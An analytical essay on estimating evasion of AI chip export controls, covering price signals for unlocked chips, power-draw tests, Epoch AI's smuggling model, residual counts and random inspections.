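Black-market prices of smuggled chips say little about the amount of smuggling, but a price gap between locked and unlocked versions of the same chip is easier to interpret. Suppose locked chips sell for $25,000 and unlocked ones for $35,000. A trader who can unlock a chip for $4,000, including the risk of ruining it or getting caught, makes $6,000 on each. Other traders will want the same profit. They will bid up the price of locked chips and undercut each other on unlocked ones until the gap is no more than $4,000. If c is the full cost of unlocking a chip, competition therefore keeps

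price of an unlocked chip − price of a locked chip ≤ c

The price gap has a second upper limit, because nobody will pay a larger premium for an unlocked chip than the extra performance is worth to them. The invented cases below combine both limits.

| Cost of unlocking | Value of the extra performance to buyers | Price gap | Unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | At most $1,000 | Common |
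| $50,000 | $10,000 | About $10,000 | Rare |
| $50,000 | $500 | About $500 | Rare |

In these cases, a high premium for unlocked chips points to little evasion, though readers familiar with smuggling might assume the opposite. The price gap between locked and unlocked chips is widest when almost nobody can unlock a chip cheaply enough to sell it, and the unlocked chips on the market are ones that the maker sold without a lock. The gap nearly disappears when unlocking is easy and common, but also when the limit doesn't bother anyone, so a narrow gap alone is not evidence of evasion.

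A wide price gap between locked and never-locked chips shows that the limit holds for most buyers, but not necessarily for all. A large AI developer could spend $20 million, or only $400 per chip, finding a way to unlock its own 50,000 chips. If it kept the method secret and sold none of the chips, the market price wouldn't change. The gap can also stay wide for a while if only a few specialists can unlock chips, or if buyers don't trust their work. A chip that a trader has unlocked has no warranty and might stop working. If customers therefore pay $3,000 less for it than for a never-locked chip, the gap can be $3,000 more than c.

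The cost c may also change suddenly. Petrie expects physical attacks on his licensing system to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, so their cost per chip would stay high. With a firmware flaw, by contrast, most of the cost is in finding it. He warns that owners who hadn't installed later updates could go on exploiting a single flawed release indefinitely. The price gap could then collapse within weeks, which would be a more useful warning than the size of the gap on any one day.

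Which of the two prices moves also suggests why the gap is closing. If people learn to unlock chips cheaply, locked chips become more valuable and their price should rise towards the unlocked price. If buyers stop caring about the limit, the unlocked price should fall towards the locked one. In the $25,000 and $35,000 example, a gap that closes at $33,000 suggests the limit has failed, while one that closes at $25,000 suggests demand for the extra performance has gone.

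Owners who unlock chips in place may never sell them, so rental prices could be more revealing than sale prices. An unlocking cost of $5,000, spread over three years at 80% use, comes to about 24 cents an hour. If unlocked chips rent for several dollars an hour more than locked ones, most owners evidently can't unlock theirs that cheaply. This comparison only works where owners openly rent out unlocked chips, which they might not do if unlocking were illegal.

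### Nvidia's cap on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded with Lite Hash Rate (LHR) cards, which ran games normally but mined Ethereum at about half speed. The cap was technically ambitious because the card had to detect what kind of work it was doing. Petrie thinks his licensing system would probably be simpler, since it only has to switch a chip on or off.

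The RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 come close to a natural experiment because Nvidia first sold them without the cap and then, from about May 2021, with it. Buyers could choose between two versions of the same card that differed mainly in mining speed, and second-hand sellers advertised the uncapped ones as "non-LHR". This fits the theory that miners had a reason to pay extra for an uncapped card while the cap still worked.

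The cap failed in stages, and the theory predicts that the price gap shrank with each one. By August 2021, miners could reach about 70% of full speed on capped cards. Their loss fell from 50% of a card's mining output to 30%, so the most extra that a miner should have paid for an uncapped card fell by two-fifths. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that it could restore full speed on most of the cards. After that, the gap should have fallen almost to zero.

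But the price premium for uncapped cards should have fallen by then anyway. Mining income dropped as the price of Ethereum's currency fell, and Ethereum stopped using miners altogether on 15 September 2022, about 130 days after the NiceHash announcement. Miners had long known this was coming, though not the exact date. Suppose an uncapped card earned an extra $3 a day in late 2021, with 300 days of mining left, and an extra $1 a day by May 2022. The most extra value it could have over a capped card would fall from $900 to $130, even if nobody had defeated the cap.

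The narrowing gap could therefore have come from the broken cap, the slump in mining or both. Comparing each version with a graphics card that was no use for mining Ethereum, such as one with too little memory, would help to separate the two causes. If the broken cap was the main cause, capped cards should have gained value against that card in the days after the announcement. If the slump was the main cause, uncapped cards should have lost value against it. The comparison would need actual sale prices for matching cards in the same condition, because a year of constant mining lowered the value of either version. Without those prices, the LHR cards illustrate the price test but don't confirm that it works.

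AI chips would have the same problem if demand changed. A new model design that needed less communication between chips would make a networking cap matter less, and the gap would narrow even if no one had removed the cap.

### Cards with added memory

Gamers Nexus found repair shops rebuilding graphics cards with extra memory, which is different from removing a chip's built-in limit. In one well-known example, Chinese workshops have rebuilt Nvidia's RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes of memory instead of the original 24. The added memory lets the card run larger AI models.

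4090 cards rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory have been modified, but not necessarily unlocked. The original memory size is a product feature rather than a restriction the chip enforces. Adding memory also leaves a card's total processing performance unchanged, since that measure counts only the speed and bit length of its operations. The card may still have reached China illegally, because the United States restricted sales of the 4090 there in late 2023. Advertisements for rebuilt cards rarely show when the cards arrived, so counting every 48-gigabyte card as a case of evasion would mix lawful imports with smuggled ones. It would also wrongly treat the extra memory as an offence.

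The trade shows that skilled workshops can alter complicated hardware and sell the results openly. If China received locked chips and didn't forbid unlocking, unlocking services might advertise as openly there. In a country where unlocking was a crime, they would probably be much harder to find.

### Power draw under a speed cap

Removing a speed cap lets a chip do more work per second, which usually takes more electricity. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each use 0.9 kW at full load when capped and 1.3 kW when uncapped, including their share of the server's power. The site draws up to 9 MW with the caps on and up to 13 MW with them off. If the regulator knows the site holds nothing else, a steady draw of 13 MW is very strong evidence that somebody has removed the caps.

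A lower reading is much harder to interpret, because chips are not always busy. Suppose an idle chip uses 0.3 kilowatts. A capped site then averages 6.6 MW if its chips are busy 60% of the time, and 9 MW if they are always busy. An uncapped site whose chips are busy 60% of the time also averages 9 MW, so its electricity bill would not look suspicious. If the cap halved each chip's speed, that site would still get 20% more computing than the cap allowed.

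Short peaks in power use are more informative than monthly averages, because the capped chips together can never draw more than 9 MW. But an owner who expects a check can schedule work so that the total never exceeds 9 MW.

Estimates from satellite images are too rough to show that a limit has been removed. The two full-load figures, 9 MW with the cap and 13 MW without it, differ by a factor of 1.44, and Epoch AI expects its estimates from cooling equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Even if images could measure the power in use that accurately, about 80% of estimates would fall between 6.4 and 12.6 MW for a 9 MW site, and between 9.3 and 18.2 MW for a 13 MW site. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, an estimate of exactly 13 MW would be only about 2.7 times as likely for the uncapped site as for a fully loaded capped one. Someone who had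 put the chance that the limit was removed at 2% would then raise it to about 5%.

Counting fans is even less useful, because it shows how much heat a building can remove rather than how much it is removing. Unlocking chips adds no fans, though it might force the owner to add some later if the building was designed for 9 MW and has little spare cooling capacity. New chillers beside a hall whose declared chips haven't changed would be worth asking about, though the owner may be preparing for more servers.

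Comparing meter readings from the same site before and after the suspected change would avoid most of the error. Ideally, an inspector would confirm that the caps were in place, run all the chips at full load and record the power. Any later reading well above that level would need an explanation.

Power draw is also a poor test of whether someone has removed a networking cap. Faster links use some extra power, and chips use more when they spend less time waiting for data, but a change in the type of work can have the same effect. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to infer what chips are doing from measurements such as power consumption when the owner is trying to hide it. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the owner's code, because the inspectors could then learn what readings each kind of work produces.

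### Power draw after a licence expires

An expired licence is much easier to check, because the chips should be doing nothing. Normal swings in use therefore can't explain extra power draw. At the invented site, 10,000 halted chips would draw about 3 MW. If the owner had defeated the licence check and kept the chips busy 60% of the time, they would draw 9 MW.

Suppose 90% of owners who defeat the check keep running a heavy load, and 1% of honest sites show a similar load. The likelihood ratio is 90, so observing a heavy load would raise the probability of evasion from 2% to about 65%. An inspector could then visit and see whether the unlicensed chips were running.

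An honest site could show such a load because the owner has replaced the expired chips with others that need no licence. The owner may also have saved up licences, a problem that Petrie discusses. Ten of his example licences would keep an H100 running for almost ten weeks after the regulator issued the last one. The regulator can't tell when the chips should stop unless it knows how many unused licences the owner holds.

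Longer licences delay the test further. Petrie thinks a chip may have only enough secure memory to record tens or hundreds of used licences over its lifetime. If a chip had room for 100 over five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, or at least three months if it had room for 20.

An owner who unlocks only a few chips could still escape notice. If 500 of the 10,000 chips kept running at full load, the site would draw 3.5 MW instead of 3 MW. Several hundred ordinary servers in the same building could also draw that extra 0.5 MW.

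The power test also requires the regulator to know where the chips are. If the regulator finds chips missing and stops licensing them, as Petrie suggests, a smuggler has to unlock them to keep using them. But the chips could be in any building with enough electricity, so the regulator wouldn't know which meter to read.

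## How well do the signals combine into an estimate of total evasion?

To estimate total evasion, researchers have to combine many pieces of evidence, such as prices, photographs and customs gaps, and guess how much they have missed. The most detailed attempt is a model that Epoch AI published in April 2026. It covers only chips physically smuggled into China through the end of 2025, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

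Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates total smuggling twice, once from known cases of diversion and once from the number of sellers in China. It gives each uncertain input a range, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and records the resulting totals. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is only if the ranges are sensible.

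### Adding up the known cases

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from indictments and press reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest is a college student's six A100s. The two largest, Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up 89% of the total.

Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what the sources allege is accurate. It also has to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed, so it divides by the detection rate:

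estimated total = alleged total × share that is accurate ÷ detection rate

Keeping 80% of 282,000 H100e leaves about 226,000. If that is 10% of all smuggling, the total is about 2.3 million H100e. If it is 25%, the total is about 900,000, and if it is 80%, about 280,000. The total estimated from the same list of cases therefore varies by a factor of eight, depending on what share of smuggling the list is assumed to cover.

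Epoch AI's median for the diversion side is lower, at about 530,000 H100e, although its median detection rate is about 25%. The estimate is lower mainly because Epoch AI discounts the two largest cases separately. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. The middle of each range gives a known total of about 191,000 H100e instead of 282,000.

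| Known cases, before keeping 80% | Detection rate 10% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at full size (282,000 H100e) | 2.3 million | 900,000 | 380,000 | 280,000 |
| Two largest discounted (191,000) | 1.5 million | 610,000 | 250,000 | 190,000 |
| Same, with nothing from Megaspeed (136,000) | 1.1 million | 430,000 | 180,000 | 140,000 |

The discounts bring the estimate at a 25% detection rate down to 610,000. Smaller discounts on other cases and the way the simulation combines the ranges probably account for the rest of the difference.

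The last row matters because the evidence on Megaspeed has changed since April. Grunewald reports that Nvidia's first audit found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips, but that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It also said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg's reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the estimate at a 25% detection rate falls by about 180,000 H100e, more than three times what the discounted Megaspeed case contributed to the list.

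New allegations have the opposite effect. The 240,000 chips that Alice Huang allegedly helped move to China would add about 770,000 H100e to the estimate if none of them were already on the list. That increase would probably be too large. Suppose smugglers have moved 600,000 H100e, of which 150,000 are known, and a new indictment exposes another 150,000 of those. The total is still 600,000, but the detection rate has risen from 25% to 50%. An analyst who kept using 25% would double the estimate to 1.2 million.

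ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after news of a single case, Supermicro. Some increase was reasonable, because finding a large scheme that nobody had suspected makes other hidden schemes more likely, but how large it should have been is a matter of judgement.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median estimate partly on estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier transactions in the records, whereas earlier drug shipments usually leave no invoices.

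The figure for corporate fraud matches the estimate in a study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the books closely. Comparing those clients with other companies suggested that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. Chip smuggling has had no comparable event that led someone to examine a large group of customers regardless of suspicion.

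The rate could be higher for chips because servers are expensive, only a few companies make them, and many journalists are looking for smugglers. But smugglers may have help from China's Ministry of State Security, and the American agency that enforces the rules is small. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the annual budget for enforcing export controls is $55 million.

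Epoch AI also gives its range as 10% to 80% in the main text, but as 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%, in a note. The note probably describes the actual model, because the median of a range that is symmetrical on a log scale is the geometric mean of its endpoints (the square root of their product), which is 24.5% for 10% to 60% and 28% for 10% to 80%. The choice of range mainly affects the low estimates, as the table shows.

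A single rate also hides the difference between large and small schemes. Large orders attract attention, as when the order for 2,400 H100s triggered an inspection by Nvidia. Suppose authorities and journalists detect 60% of smuggling by large operations like the two biggest cases but only 5% of smuggling by small ones. The 252,000 H100e in those two cases would then imply a total of 420,000, while the other 30,000 would imply 600,000. Small smugglers would account for most of the trade, even though they make up only about a tenth of the known total.

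### Multiplying sellers by sales

Epoch AI bases its resale estimate on the number of sellers in China and how many chips each sold, not on the detection rate. For 2024, it assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers, based on newspapers' counts of distributors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it widens the range to 20 to 200 sellers because fewer reports counted them. It also allows for much larger sellers while the United States was restricting the H20. During that period, one dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months.

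The middle of the 2024 ranges, on a log scale, is about 75 sellers with 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. The estimate also depends on how closely sellers' sales move together. If they all rise and fall together, the median is 118,000, and a rough calculation gives a 90% range of 19,000 to 750,000. If each seller's sales are independent, high and low figures partly cancel out, and a few very large sellers reliably raise the average to about 2,700 chips per seller. The median is then about 200,000, with a narrower range of 100,000 to 420,000. Epoch AI assumes something in between, which is sensible because a new rule affects all sellers, but some are better connected than others.

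Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers (90% range 57% to 96%), so it divides the result by that share, which would raise the 118,000 chips to about 144,000. For all years together, the resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Blending the two estimates

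The diversion-side estimate has a median of 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gives it more weight than the resale-side estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Yet the combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the resale figure than to the diversion figure.

This happens because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two sides rather than averaging the two medians, and both sides have a small chance of a very high total. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million. Both medians are 500,000, but averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely combinations, and the median of those nine averages is 800,000. The result is higher because the high value is much further from 500,000 than the low value is, so a high draw moves the average more.

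Averaging also narrows the range. The top is about nine times the bottom in the diversion estimate and ten times in the resale estimate, but only 5.5 times in the combined estimate (290,000 to 1.6 million). The narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Some are, since a wrong guess about the detection rate doesn't affect the number of sellers. But both estimates rely heavily on journalists, and five of the 12 diversion cases are also evidence for the resale estimate. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

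### Why agreement between estimates means little

Two other groups have published totals. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy small batches from resellers and through cloud companies that buy large orders and secretly send some of the chips on. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e.

| Estimate, in H100e (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
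|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from Grunewald and Fist) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The first two figures for 2024 describe the same chips. About a third of the chips in Grunewald and Fist's model were slower A100s, so Epoch AI converted their estimate to 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk instead counted every chip as an H100. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

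The similarity of the three totals is weak evidence that they are right, because they rely on much of the same data. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI also took its 2024 range for the number of sellers, and most of its range for sales per seller, from Grunewald and Fist. All three estimates depend on a small set of newspaper investigations. If reporters in 2024 mistook one dealer with several shopfronts for several dealers, all three would be too high.

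The ranges are also so wide that the estimates would be unlikely to disagree. The top of Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024 is about 45 times the bottom, so Epoch AI's figure for that year could have been half or twice as large and still fallen well inside that range.

ChinaTalk also checked its total against an independent estimate. It added up sources of supply and put all the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100e. A colleague got nearly the same number by working out how much China's AI models need, and the two compared results only after finishing. But smuggled chips are just 16% of that total, and the estimate for rented chips abroad is very uncertain. If smuggling were twice as large and rental smaller by the same amount, the two totals would agree just as well.

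Trade data offer a better test because they don't come from journalists' interviews. Juniewicz found a gap between Malaysian and Chinese records that would represent at most 128,000 chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips smuggled through 2025. The figures are compatible because Malaysia is only one route, but the gap may have causes other than smuggling, so it can't confirm Epoch AI's estimate.

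### Counting what is left over

Another approach starts with all the AI chips in the world and subtracts the ones whose owners are known:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this residual method to Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. (These figures probably count H100e rather than actual chips, since ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e.) Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data center.

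The number of unexplained chips can be higher or lower than the number evading the rules. Some unexplained chips belong to universities, banks and small cloud companies that don't announce what they own, and others are in warehouses, in transit or broken. Smuggled chips can also be left out of the count, because analysts usually trace chips through sales. If a Malaysian company bought a chip and secretly sent it to China, analysts may still count it as the Malaysian company's.

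The subtraction also magnifies errors. If the estimate of world production is 5% too high, the remainder is a million H100e too high, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

The same problem arises for China alone. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 does about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, so if the official's figure was also for 16-bit, China had about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting ChinaTalk's lawful total of nearly 1.4 million leaves roughly 240,000. But the lawful total could be anywhere from about 1 million to 1.7 million, so the remainder could be from zero to about 650,000. It is also unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

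Nanos and colleagues avoid one of these weaknesses by comparing shipments of Nvidia chips with the chips installed in data centers outside China, so a chip that disappears after its sale counts as missing. Their estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts would equal about 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.9 million if they were all Blackwells. Both are well above Epoch AI's median, but they wrote in December 2026, and their figure may include chips smuggled that year. Much of their data is private, so outsiders can't check how they treated chips that were stored until a data center was ready.

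Their public evidence is a useful addition to the Malaysian trade gap, which couldn't show what was inside the servers. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. But some may have been lawful. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s, enough for 5,000 servers, have entered mainland China since Washington allowed those sales in December 2025.

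### "A drop in the bucket"

Nvidia acknowledges much less smuggling than these estimates suggest. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). In October 2026, after a security company found B300s on China Telecom's network, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

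Huang later conceded to the Senate Banking Committee, on 3 December, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). But The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, and that Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that Huang gave senators no total either. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to count how many chips went to which data centers.

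Nvidia's earlier figure of less than 0.5% of installed hardware would be at most about 100,000 H100e if it applied to the world total of 20 million. That is about a third of the low end of Epoch AI's range, and less than the Supermicro case alone if all those servers reached China. The figure fits the evidence better if Nvidia counts only proven diversion. Epoch AI's median is about 3% of the world's computing power, so smuggling could be a small part of Nvidia's business even if Epoch AI is right.

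But the export controls are meant to limit China's computing power, so China's total is the better comparison. Epoch AI's median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and the upper end of its range would be most of it. Even Nvidia's 0.5% would be about 8%, assuming 1.2 million H100e of lawful chips. Smuggled chips also tend to be better for training than the chips China can buy lawfully. Grunewald and Fist estimated that 140,000 smuggled chips would be 6% of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024, but 10% of the training capacity.

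### Replacing the guess with random inspections

Tax authorities have a better way to estimate the evasion they miss. The US Internal Revenue Service audits some returns because they look suspicious and others at random. It uses the random audits to estimate total evasion, because the suspicious returns are not typical. It then adds an allowance for income that even its auditors fail to find.

A regulator could do the same with chips. Nvidia and the server makers could supply the serial numbers of, say, 20 million chips, and the regulator could pick 2,000 at random and ask each owner to produce that exact chip. Inspectors would not have to enter China to do this. If 60 chips were missing, the missing share would be 3%, with a margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points. That would put the total between 450,000 and 750,000, a far narrower range than Epoch AI's. If the regulator already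 knew of 150,000 missing chips, it could calculate a detection rate of about 25% instead of using one from tax evasion.

Choosing 100 owners and checking 20 chips at each would be cheaper than visiting up to 2,000 addresses, but the estimate would be less precise because smuggling is concentrated in a few companies. If 3% of owners had sold all their chips to China and the rest had sold none, a sample of 100 could easily include between zero and six of those sellers, so the estimated total could be anywhere from zero to 1.2 million chips. The regulator could reduce this error by inspecting more owners in high-risk countries and giving each of those results less weight in the total.

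Honest owners also lose track of chips, scrap them or lawfully resell them. Every percentage point of chips missing for these innocent reasons would add 200,000 to the estimate unless inspectors followed up each missing chip. Some owners would refuse to cooperate, and a regulator could hardly assume that all of them were honest or that all were guilty. Inspectors could most easily get access to chips sold in the future, because the United States could make inspection a condition of the export licence.

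Such inspections are largely absent from current plans. Koopmanschap and Barten collected policies from eight proposals for international AI agreements. These policies include permanent on-site inspectors and challenge inspections, which are visits to investigate a suspicion, but there is no separate category for random sampling.

None of the existing models covers unlocked chips. The diversion method scales up from known cases, and because there are no known cases of unlocked AI chips, it gives a total of zero at any detection rate. The resale method needs a count of sellers of unlocked chips, and nobody has counted any. The residual method would also miss unlocked chips, because unlocking a chip doesn't change its owner.

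Random inspections could cover unlocked chips if inspectors tested the chips instead of only reading their serial numbers. As with fake servers, if about 300 randomly chosen capped chips were speed-tested and none exceeded the cap, that would be enough to show that fewer than 1% were unlocked. With 20 million capped chips in the world, that would still allow almost 200,000 unlocked ones. The visits would have to be unannounced, because an owner who had removed a cap through software might be able to restore it before the inspectors arrived.
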